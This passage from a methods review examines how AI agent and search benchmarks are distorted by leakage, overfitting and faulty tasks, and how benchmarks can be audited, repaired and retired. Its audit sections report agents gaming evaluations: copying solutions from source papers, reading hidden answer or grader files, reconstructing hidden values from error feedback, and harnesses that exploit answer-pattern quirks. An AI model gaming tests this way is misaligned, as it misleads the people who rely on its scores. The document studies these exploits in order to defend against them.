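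Comparing best scores wastes most of the information in a pool of 30 baseline runs. If a new method were no better than the baseline, the best of its five runs would still beat all 30 one time in seven. Comparing averages with random relabelling is much more sensitive. There are 324,632 ways to choose five runs out of 35, so if all five new runs beat all 30 baseline runs, the p-value would be about 0.000003. Researchers who care mainly about the best result can still report it, but they would need more baseline runs to test it properly.

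A shared pool of baseline runs also creates new risks. If 20 groups each test a worthless method at the 5 percent significance level, on average one will appear to succeed. Their errors are also linked, because if the pool's runs performed poorly by chance, every method later compared with them looks better than it should. Groups could reduce both risks by reporting every method they tried and adding some baseline runs of their own.

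Researchers can also use the stored runs to test new rules for stopping weak runs or dividing a budget, without calling a model. If they pick the best of many rules this way, they should confirm it on new runs, preferably on a problem outside the pool.

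## How leakage between protocol and method distorts results

*Leakage* occurs when choices or information pass between the protocol and the search method, so that the score no longer reflects the method alone. Testing a chosen stopping rule on new runs guards against this.

Leakage can come from the protocol when a designer builds in something that suits one method. ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve normally start circle packing from a program that can already compute the largest radii for a given set of centres. When Gideoni and colleagues put a similar function in the prompt, repeated sampling's best score rose from 2.632 to 2.63598, level with ShinkaEvolve's.

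Leakage can also run the other way, when a method picks up information the designer meant to withhold, such as the final tests, the answers or the grader's files. This often happens without anyone breaking a rule, because a search that optimises a score will use whatever raises it.

### Searching on the tasks that decide the score

Much of the evidence concerns *harness evolution*, the automatic revision of an agent's harness in response to its results. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran ten rounds of it on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The share of tasks solved in one attempt rose from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. They picked the best harness by its score on the same 89 tasks, so luck probably raised the published figure somewhat.

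*Meta-Harness* (2026) also uses these 89 tasks for both the search and the final score. The paper treats the benchmark as a "discovery problem", in which the goal is a harness that does well on these tasks, and reports checks for task-specific text in the harness. Treating the benchmark as a discovery problem works for circle packing, where the packing itself is the result people want. But people want to use a harness on other tasks, and its score on the tasks used in the search may not predict how well it will do on those.

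Wang and colleagues, who found that revising a harness helped in long games, also tested harness revision on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the same 89 tasks. They gave three models five attempts per task and compared four ways of using those attempts. In repeated sampling, the model makes each attempt independently. In sequential refinement, it sees its previous attempt. Harness evolution, tested using Lin and colleagues' method, revises one harness for all the tasks after each round. Per-task revision edits the harness separately for each task.

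Every method ran both with and without feedback from the benchmark's tests, which also decide the final score. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged across the three models.

| Method | Without test feedback | With test feedback | At least one success in five attempts, with test feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Repeated sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
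| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task revision | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

With test feedback, repeated sampling leads harness evolution by 82.0 to 69.7, but the comparison is uneven because repeated sampling can submit whichever of its five attempts passes the tests, while 69.7 is the success rate of a single attempt. Counting a success in any of five attempts for both methods shrinks the gap to 3 points, and GPT-5.4 mini accounts for all of it. Repeated sampling is slightly ahead with Claude Opus 4.6 (84.8 to 83.2) and slightly behind with GPT-5.4 (87.1 to 89.3).

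The table still gives reason to doubt the evolved harness. Its success rate in a single attempt is only 2.1 points above the starting harness's, and chance can produce a difference that large. With GPT-5.4 mini, the unchanged starting harness scored 59.4 in the experiment without feedback and 56.9 in the one with it, although feedback can't affect a single first attempt.

Wang and colleagues then split the tasks, evolving a harness on 45, choosing the best version on another 10, and testing it on the remaining 34. The starting and evolved harnesses both averaged 63.2 percent on those 34 tasks. With the evolved harness, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the number of rounds for Opus did not help.

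This is good evidence against a large general improvement, but not against a small one. With 34 tasks and two runs, one extra success raises a model's score by about 1.5 points, so the experiment could easily miss a real gain of a few points. The search also had about half as many tasks to learn from as before.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat result to shortcuts that work only for particular tasks. They found many such edits, for example a note of which software version to install, but mainly in per-task revision, where storing facts about one task is natural. The edits to the shared harness were mostly general, such as reminders to produce output before time runs out. Their inspection therefore only weakly supports this explanation.

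Lin and colleagues' own transfer tests suggest something similar. Their evolved harness raised the scores of three other model families by 5.1 to 10.1 points, which they took as a sign of general engineering experience. But those models worked on the same 89 tasks, so the gains could also come from knowledge of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the score rose only from 75.2 to 75.6 percent, or two more repairs, though the agent used 12 percent fewer tokens.

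Lin and colleagues' method had a second possible source of leakage. Before the second round, an "explore agent" gathers material from outside the benchmark. Wang and colleagues, who switched this agent off, describe the material as harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. Lin and colleagues describe it more mildly, as a few reusable skills that later rounds may delete, drawn from public references on coding agents and the source code of their own framework. Either way, a gain with the agent switched on could come partly from other people's work, so it does not measure the search alone.

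Harness evolution can produce gains that carry over to new tasks. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started from a 49-line harness and let each model revise it after working on 60 training tasks from each of five benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks that the search never used, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 66.7 to 84.7 percent, averaged over three separate evolution runs. Across all five benchmarks, it gained 5.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 8.6). A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 9.2 points, mainly because its revised harness deleted parts of the conversation that the model still needed.

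Almost all of Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. The original harness did not shorten long outputs or stop slow commands, and fixing such faults helps on many kinds of task. Wang and colleagues also started from a very simple harness, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. Xu used a newer model and a wider range of training tasks. Nobody has tested these possible explanations separately.

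### Choosing the best of many candidates on few questions

A separate validation set also leaks if a method uses it to choose among many candidates. In Gideoni and colleagues' AIME experiment, the automatically chosen programs, called agent scaffolds, lost more accuracy on the 2025 questions than hand-written majority votes, partly because luck had raised the scaffolds' 2024 scores. Testing one scaffold typically costs between $1 and $10, so researchers use small validation sets.

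The larger fall may be partly due to luck, but the scaffolds may also suit the 30 questions from 2024 better than others. Repeating the same questions more times can't reveal this. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a scaffold that happens to handle two of them well gains almost 7.

The leakage also affected the comparison between methods. With three tests per question, repeated sampling appeared to find better scaffolds than ShinkaEvolve and ADAS. With ten, Gideoni and colleagues estimated a 49 percent probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffolds beat those from repeated sampling, so the two were effectively tied. They recommend at least 300 question evaluations for final results, or ten per AIME question, with confidence intervals.

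### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

Held-out tasks usually come from the same benchmark as the search tasks, and may share its quirks. Ding, Lu and colleagues (*Harness-Delta Attribution*, 2026) describe an example in LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for the search, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. The option saying this was the right answer all 21 times. All three harness-evolution systems they tested found the pattern and built it into their harnesses.

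The test questions contain the same pattern. With the smallest model, one evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't. Without this split, its overall accuracy of 60 percent on unseen questions would look like successful generalisation.

To estimate how common such gains are, Ding and colleagues divide the improvement from a starting harness H₀ to an evolved harness H into three parts:

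S(H) − S(H₀)
= [S(H) − S(H without shortcuts)]
+ [S(H₀ with as much computing as H) − S(H₀)]
+ [S(H without shortcuts) − S(H₀ with as much computing as H)]

The first bracket measures overfitting. An agent looks for and disables rules in the harness that exploit quirks of the benchmark, and a person reviews its choices. The second bracket measures how much the old harness improves when it gets the extra compute that the new one uses, for example by answering several times and taking a vote. The third is the remainder, which may be a real improvement.

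Ding and colleagues found significant gains in 21 of 25 combinations of system, model and benchmark. On average, overfitting explained 54 percent of the gain and extra computing 14 percent. Averaging their results by benchmark shows how much these figures depend on the tasks:

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
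| LiveMath (mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54 percent average therefore comes almost entirely from two benchmarks with patterns that are easy to exploit. On ALFWorld, some evolved harnesses became ordinary programs that never called the language model, yet solved nearly all the held-out tasks. Ding and colleagues suspect that the strong model that wrote them had prior knowledge of how the benchmark was built.

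The software-repair row is less encouraging than it looks, because the remainder can contain overfitting that the agent failed to find. For two of the five combinations, the whole gain was in the remainder, but the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

Another way to find shared shortcuts is to change how the tasks are presented but not their content. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, where agents answer questions about US Treasury documents. In these documents, 95 percent of unit statements, such as "millions", come directly before a table. A harness that always looks for units just above a table will find them in these documents, even for held-out questions, but might not in documents with a different layout.

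On 21 held-out software-repair tasks, an existing method called HarnessEvolve improved the starting harness by 8.57 points. When Zhu and colleagues changed the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of fields in tool outputs, the gain fell to 3.81 points. The gain for a harness from their own method, which searches for such changes during evolution, fell from 11.43 to 10.48 points. HarnessEvolve's loss is equivalent to one task in 21, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

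### Answers and graders within reach

Some leaks give a method the answer. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call a protocol valid if an agent can't earn a high score without the ability the benchmark claims to measure. They describe failure in three steps. The protocol *exposes* something useful, such as a published solution, a readable test file or feedback that reveals a hidden value. An agent then *exploits* it, and the score *misleads* readers, who take it as evidence of the intended ability.

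All three steps need evidence. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it, the score is still valid. The middle step is sometimes missing. In one case, a grader gave full marks to an empty summary of a book chapter, and the score was wrong even though no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

Shao and colleagues measure the damage with the gap:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is a method's score with the shortcut, S_intended is its score on the same task without it, and G is the difference between them. A method that uses the shortcut in a fraction u of its runs has an average score of roughly S_intended + u·G, so a comparison is distorted when two methods use the shortcut at different rates. Suppose G is 0.45 for both methods. Method 1 would score 0.50 without the shortcut and uses it in 20 percent of runs, while method 2 would score 0.40 and uses it in 80 percent. The published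 scores would be 0.59 and 0.76, so the weaker method would rank first. If both used the shortcut equally often, their scores would be too high but in the right order. A method that tries many different approaches has more chances to find a shortcut, so leaks may favour broad searches.

Shao and colleagues report gaps between 0.45 and 1.00 for the five cases where they had a score for comparison. These are selected cases, so the range is not an estimate of typical inflation. The smallest gap comes from Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific research problems. Runs whose answers closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. Nobody assigned access to the paper at random, so some of that difference could have other causes.

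Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks and found problems in 431, or 18 percent. That overall rate means little because they preselected suspicious logs for five of the benchmarks. Frontier Science accounts for 331 of the 431. In most of those runs, the agent found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. They report a rate of 67 percent for Frontier Science, but they audited only the 494 successful runs out of 960, so the 331 are about a third of all attempts.

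The reported rate for AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, is almost the same, at 24 out of 36. But this figure counts tasks with an exposed shortcut, whether or not the agent used it. In one task, an agent had to write a fast program for joining two tables. It could have read the expected results from a file, but it wrote a real program instead. The AutoLab figure therefore measures how many tasks have weak protocols, and the share of misleading scores is lower.

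### The sorting network and the use of published answers

In another AutoLab task, the agent did use what the protocol exposed. The task was to produce a sorting network for 16 values with as few comparisons as possible. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares two values and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The task's metadata identified a known network with 60 comparisons, whose construction is public. The agent submitted that network and got full marks, and its log contains no sign of a search. Shao and colleagues conclude that the score measured the ability to retrieve a known answer.

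Using a published answer is sometimes appropriate. An engineer who needs a sorting network should look up the best one, and an agent that spent a week rediscovering it would be a worse assistant. If a benchmark tests whether agents can deliver good solutions by any means, an agent that uses the published network deserves full marks. But the task is useless for comparing search methods, because any method whose model knows the network can get full marks on its first attempt.

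An answer recalled from training is harder to classify than one the model looked up. Shao and colleagues labelled Frontier Science runs by hand and put three in which the model answered from memory in a separate category, neither copied nor derived. But a reader may not be able to tell from a log whether a model remembered a solution, read it in the task files or worked it out in private reasoning. The same doubt applies to circle packing, because the best packings are now public and newer proposer models may have seen them in training.

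### How reliable is a model as auditor?

A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, made the judgments in this audit. It received selected evidence from each log and had to cite the events, files and scores that supported its verdict. A program then checked that the cited records existed.

Shao and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs. It missed nine of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine ones, so the count of 331 is more likely to be too low than too high. On 21 runs from another benchmark, its verdicts all matched the human labels, including on runs where an agent had read a hidden file without using it.

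These error rates would be a problem on a benchmark where copying is rare. If only 5 percent of runs contained a copied solution, and the judge found 76 percent of them but wrongly flagged 17 percent of the rest, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. The 17 percent estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 genuine runs, and the false-alarm rate must be much lower on some benchmarks, since the judge flagged none of the 820 logs in five of the audited groups. Benchmark maintainers should therefore check the judge against hand-labelled runs from their own benchmark before publishing a rate. The judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the two models whose Frontier Science runs were audited, so adding a second judge from another developer would be a sensible precaution.

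### What the defences cost

A held-out grade, like the private grade that WingBench gives each recommended wing, keeps the final result out of the search signal. Its main drawback is that the tasks must be split between the search and the final test. Wang and colleagues had only 34 of 89 tasks left for the final test. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and 450 for the test, which makes the result much more precise but leaves the search with little to learn from. Testing on a second benchmark can also reveal shortcuts that all the tasks in the first one share. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a harness evolved on three system-optimisation tasks also helped on other tasks of that kind, but not clearly on unrelated ones.

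Limiting feedback makes it harder to work out hidden answers. In EdgeBench, a benchmark of long agent tasks, an agent used detailed error reports from more than 400 submissions to reconstruct values it was supposed to predict. An average score would have revealed much less, but it would also have given an honest agent less information about its mistakes. Even average scores can cause overfitting. When Ding and colleagues used average validation scores to choose among evolved harnesses, the chosen harness did better on the final test in 10 of 16 cases and worse in six.

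Isolation means keeping answers and grading code where the agent can't reach them. Xu added both to the environment only after the agent had finished. In AutoLab, 19 of the 24 exposed tasks had readable hidden files that revealed settings or weaknesses in the grading process. Isolation and fresh test inputs would therefore remove most of the problems there, though they would not stop an agent from finding a published solution online. Blocking web access would prevent this, but it would also make research tasks less realistic and could exclude agents that depend on search. A benchmark can instead allow only certain sites, but someone has to maintain the list.

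Running a simple baseline with the same budget and feedback as the new method shows how much of a gain comes from extra attempts. This requires another full set of runs, which adds to the cost. Gideoni and colleagues spent more than $70 per mathematical problem to run ShinkaEvolve and two baselines. If the baseline can use the same leak, it may match the new method while both scores are too high, so a baseline is a better check on the comparison between methods than on the scores.

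Audits of the logs can find leaks that the designer did not expect, if the benchmark keeps each run's full record, submitted work and grader output. In Xu's study, a script scanned every evaluation log and other agents checked the suspicious ones. A confirmed case would have scored zero, but they found none. People still need to check a sample of the verdicts, including some runs that the automated judge cleared, because nobody would otherwise notice the leaks it missed.

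An audit covers only the agents and the protocol that produced the logs. Several AutoLab agents did not use answers they could have read, but a newer model, or a search method that tries thousands of variations, might use them. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harnesses or scoring code change. On an open leaderboard, that means auditing every new kind of search method when it enters, even if the benchmark has not changed.

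## Repairing and renewing a benchmark without losing comparability

When an audit finds a leak, maintainers usually repair it, for example by moving an answer file or correcting a test. Every repair changes the protocol, so they need a way to do this without making old scores useless.

Even carefully prepared benchmarks need repairs. Before the release of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in November 2025, people and language models reviewed its 89 command-line tasks, and testers tried to exploit them. Within months there were more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks, according to *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Some tests rejected correct solutions that the designers had not foreseen. Other tasks broke because something outside the benchmark changed. Version 1.0 had a task that involved downloading from YouTube, and a solution could work one day and fail the next because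 YouTube kept changing its defences against bots (Terminal-Bench, 2025). A benchmark without faults still needs new tasks once the best systems solve nearly all the old ones.

### Three classes of change

Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* borrows the version numbers of software. A patch has no meaningful effect on scores, so old results carry over. A minor change affects only the verifier, so maintainers regrade saved work. A major change affects the agent's environment, so they run the agents again. Each version of the benchmark has its own leaderboard, and moving old entries to a new version requires work only on the tasks that changed. The same classes apply to search benchmarks:

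| What changes | What old results need | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects a score | A new version label | Clearer documentation, a repaired reference solution |
| The verifier or scoring rule | Rescoring of stored candidates | A tighter tolerance, a different penalty |
| Anything a method sees or uses during a run | New runs | New instructions, more memory, a larger budget |

The middle row is less reliable for search benchmarks than for Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench runs its tests after the agent has stopped, so a different verdict could not have changed what the agent did. In a search benchmark, the method receives the verifier's scores during the run and uses them to choose its next candidate. Rescoring therefore gives an exact held-out grade for a given candidate, but only an approximate result for a search.

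### Correcting a tolerance

Suppose a circle-packing benchmark has allowed overlaps of up to one millionth, and its maintainers now want to allow none. They have stored every packing, so they can run the new checker on all of them and take each run's best valid score:

S_rescored = max { s′(xₜ) : 0 ≤ t ≤ B and v′(xₜ) = 1 }

Here v′ and s′ are the new checker's verdict and score. The result is valid, because the method really did submit that packing. But a new run would compute its candidates from a different history:

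x′ₜ = A(C, H′ₜ₋₁)

Let k be the first step at which the two checkers disagree. With the same random seeds, the old and new runs would submit the same candidates up to and including step k, but could differ at every later step. The exception is repeated sampling, which doesn't use earlier results and so would submit the same candidates throughout.

In the following invented example, method 1 keeps modifying its best packing, and at step 40 it finds one with tiny overlaps. Everything it builds on that packing also has overlaps, so the exact checker rejects all its later improvements. Method 2 samples repeatedly, and its best program happens to leave small gaps between the circles.

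| Method | Original score | Stored packings, exact checker | New run, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63598 | 2.610 | 2.63598 |
| 2 | 2.632 | 2.632 | 2.632 |

Rescoring puts method 2 ahead. But if the checker had rejected the overlaps at step 40 and method 1 had responded by shrinking its circles slightly, method 1 would have stayed ahead. Rescoring by rejection therefore tends to penalise the methods that respond most to feedback.

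Shrinking each packing until it is valid, instead of rejecting it, avoids most of this damage because it lowers no score by more than 0.000026. With the old scores, a search could then have chosen wrongly only between packings whose scores differed by less than that. A small difference early in a run can still change the rest of the search, but rescoring no longer discards a whole line of work.

Loosening a verifier causes the opposite problem. If the old verifier rejected a whole family of good solutions, a method that learned from its failures would have stopped proposing them, and rescoring can recover only the ones it submitted before it stopped.

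A similar limit applies to changes in a method's own settings. Two of WingBench's baselines count an inconclusive simulation as half a failure. Yang and colleagues recalculated 103 of these baselines' recommendations with other weights. Counting an inconclusive simulation as a full failure changed 21 recommendations, and ignoring it changed 33, but none of the final results changed. Yang and colleagues do not call this a rerun, because a different weight during the search could have led to different wings.

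The same problem arose in practice when a grading service broke down and Yang and colleagues later regraded one of their agent's wings. Only then did the wing beat the agent's best score. The new score is right for the wing, but the agent never had the chance to build on it.

### Records that make rescoring possible

Rescoring requires the complete candidates as well as their scores. A complete candidate is 38 numbers for a wing, and it may be every file the agent left behind for a command-line task. Yang and colleagues no longer have the shapes of five wings they evaluated, so nobody can rescore those.

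Maintainers also need to keep the old verifier working so they can check that a changed score comes from the repair and not from newer software. This means storing the environment image, exact software versions and the seeds for any random tests. Yang and colleagues rebuilt WingBench's evaluator from its published recipe on a new machine and regraded one wing, and the score matched to the last digit. The test took more than two hours and covered only that wing, but few benchmarks report a similar check.

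Logs of what an agent read and did can reduce the number of new runs needed. Shao and colleagues store their audit records with content hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. If maintainers remove an exposed answer file, they can keep the scores of agents that never opened it and rerun only the others. New runs require the same model and the method's code and seeds, so they may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn a commercial model.

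Publishing the stored candidates lets anyone check the rescoring, but it also lets later models train on the best answers. Maintainers can publish the scores and hashes immediately and release the candidates when they retire that version of the benchmark.

### What the repairs did to Terminal-Bench scores

In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Buchanan and colleagues found a mismatch between the instructions and the tests in 16 tasks, changes in outside software or websites in 12, and insufficient computing resources or other environment problems in eight. Some tasks had more than one fault.

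They ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. The rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958, but some combinations moved by up to three places. Scores changed by up to 12.1 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gaining the most. The two weakest combinations scored slightly lower, probably because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve in either version.

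Five tasks account for 63 percent of the total change in pass rates. They are the first five in this table:

| Task | Pass rate in 2.0 | Pass rate in 2.1 | Parts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% | Tests |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% | Instructions, environment, tests, resources |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% | Tests |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% | Instructions, memory |
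| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% | Instructions, tests |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% | Reference solution |

The pass rate rose in 17 of the 28 tasks, fell in ten and stayed the same in one. If nothing changed on the other 61 tasks, these changes add about 4.2 points to the average score. The largest fall, on overfull-hbox, was also a correction. A broken build had left the old verifier without the right answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs.

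Some of the smaller changes in pass rate are probably noise. For five tasks, Buchanan and colleagues list only the reference solution as repaired, and agents do not see that solution. Excluding overfull-hbox, the pass rate still fell by five to seven points in three of the remaining four tasks and stayed level in the other.

The list of repaired parts also shows roughly how many tasks could have been rescored without new runs. Six tasks changed only in their tests, or in their tests and reference solution, so regrading the agents' final files would have been enough. These include both polyglot tasks, which had two of the three largest gains. Another 17 need new runs because their instructions, environment or resource limits changed. Under the numbering in *Continuous Benchmarks*, version 2.1 would probably count as a major release.

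Changes to resource limits can affect comparisons between agents as well as their scores. At the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness. When the limits were 32 times as long, the gap almost disappeared. In version 2.1, the maintainers raised a limit only where it was too tight, aiming for at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests require. This rule is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't depend on which agents are slow.

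In an earlier repair, the AI company Z.ai rewrote instructions that disagreed with the tests so that they stated what the tests check, while Terminal-Bench more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues prefer changing the tests because stating what they check can reveal part of the solution. Changing the tests also keeps old runs usable, since they only need to be regraded. Z.ai also adapted the environments to Claude Code and told agents in five tasks that they could not view images, which builds one harness's requirements into the protocol for every entrant.

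Software agents and people worked together to find the faults. One agent collected evidence on each task, a second proposed a diagnosis, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis, but only people could approve a repair. The agents flagged 71 percent of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 57 percent of the flagged tasks were repaired. These figures probably overstate the agents' accuracy, because the maintainers used the agents' reports to help decide what to repair.

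The maintainers' accounts of the repairs differ. They reported nine tasks with outside changes in the release note, but 12 in the later paper. In the note, they described the fault in the query-optimize task as a mismatch between two database languages, but in the paper they described it as an unstated rule against altering the database file. Both faults may have existed, and readers could check if each task had a public log.

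### Adding methods without changing the evaluator

Maintainers can avoid many version changes by keeping new methods out of the evaluator's code, as WingBench does by requiring each new method to supply only three functions. Yang and colleagues separate results from before and after a change to the evaluator or the budget, but not a correction to the documentation. Even a rebuilt software environment gets its own protocol revision.

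Newcomers can use the stored results to test whether a method connects properly to the benchmark, but not to measure how well it searches, because the results cover only wings that someone has already evaluated and a new method will propose others. Yang and colleagues also don't promise a hosted grading service or a fixed period of maintenance, so newcomers need their own computing resources to run the simulations.

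### The same Atari games under different rules

The Arcade Learning Environment, a reinforcement-learning benchmark used in hundreds of papers, provides dozens of Atari games through one programming interface. It fixed the tasks but left much of the evaluation protocol open. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) documented how differently papers ran the same games and proposed common settings.

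| Choice | Practice in earlier papers | Proposed setting |
|---|---|---|
| End of a training episode | Loss of one life, or game over | Game over |
| Games used for tuning | A few, all of them, or each game separately | A few set aside for tuning |
| Amount of training | Number of episodes, or number of frames | Number of frames, including skipped ones |
| Reported score | Final policy, best policy, or area under the learning curve | Average of the latest training episodes, at several points |
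| Randomness | None, or one of several kinds | "Sticky actions" |

The last setting matters because the original games are fully predictable. An algorithm called the Brute exploits this by storing the best sequence of moves it has found. With sticky actions, the game repeats the player's previous action 25 percent of the time instead of using the new one. On the game Asterix, this cut the Brute's score from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

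The choice of settings could matter as much as several years of progress in algorithms. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) retested Rainbow, a successor to DQN, under the proposed settings. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20 to 2.61 percent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the human world record. That 1.59-point drop is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under equal conditions. Toromanoff and his colleagues used their own version of Rainbow and ran most games only once, so the settings may not explain the whole drop.

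The proposal also did not standardise the maximum length of a game. Some papers stopped play after five minutes and others after 30. In games where a good agent never dies, the longer limit gives about six times the score. Toromanoff and colleagues suggested having no practical limit, but ending a game if the agent goes five minutes without any reward.

Researchers only partly adopted the common settings. The environment has used sticky actions by default since version 0.5.0, according to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework, does too. But Farama Foundation's *Environments* still lists an older version without them and calls it the most popular. Even the recommended version gives each game a reduced set of actions instead of all 18.

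The computing time needed for retraining is a likely reason. The new settings affect training, so rescoring an old agent can't show how it would have learned under them. Toromanoff and colleagues estimate that training one agent on all 61 games takes more than a year on a single graphics card. Keeping both versions available under different names at least lets readers see which results they can compare.

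### When systems solve the whole benchmark

A stable protocol does not keep a benchmark hard. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models (see also Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). OpenAI had already announced that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench. Scores this high can still be comparable with earlier ones, but they leave almost no room to measure further improvement.

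Open-ended scores can delay this. Benchmarks that measure the speed of an encryption program or how little effort a solution takes have no fixed maximum. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, so ARC Prize could keep comparing action counts after several models had solved every level. An open-ended score helps only while better solutions exist and competitors can find them. In circle packing, the leading methods have all stopped at 2.63598.

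The protocol also can't keep answers out of training data. If a newer model has seen published solutions, it has an advantage over an older one under the same rules. Hidden tasks help until someone leaks them. Some coding benchmarks keep adding problems to give models ones they haven't seen, but Buchanan and colleagues point out that this doesn't fix old problems that break.

New tasks can use the same interface, budget and scoring rule, so existing methods can run on them unchanged. The scores are still not interchangeable, because the new tasks may be easier or harder. Maintainers can run several old methods on both sets and fit a line between the scores. Terminal-Bench's two versions show how rough such a conversion is, even with 61 tasks in common:

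score on 2.1 ≈ 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60 percent on the old version should score about 64.5 percent on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than seven points higher than the formula predicts, so the formula describes the group of agents better than it describes individual agents.

Releasing repairs separately from new tasks also helps, because when a release includes both, a changed score could come from either. *Every benchmark is broken* notes that new versions often bring entirely new tasks, and argues for a Terminal-Bench 2.1 that would only fix errors, so that models would need new runs only on the repaired tasks.

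### When to retire a version

Repairing a benchmark is worthwhile when the faults affect a minority of tasks and systems still score differently on the rest. Retiring it is better when the top systems are almost level, the answers are public, or tasks depend on a website that nobody can freeze. Retiring it is also better when repairs would require rerunning nearly every old method, since a new set of harder tasks would then take about as much work and measure more.

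Newer versions can quickly replace a repaired benchmark. Snorkel AI (2026) reported in August that Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 had already come out, less than four months after 2.1. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* now marks its leaderboard as archived, with GPT-6 Astra first at 87.4 percent. The repair was still useful, because it showed that faults in the tasks caused many apparent failures on version 2.0. Without it, some of the measured progress of later models might have come only from guessing better what the tests checked for.

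An archived benchmark can also remain informative for weaker systems. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has archived Terminal-Bench 2.1 as well, but the weakest models in its table score between 11 and 26 percent. Developers of small models can therefore still use it to measure improvement, as long as the maintainers keep the tasks, verifier and environment images available.
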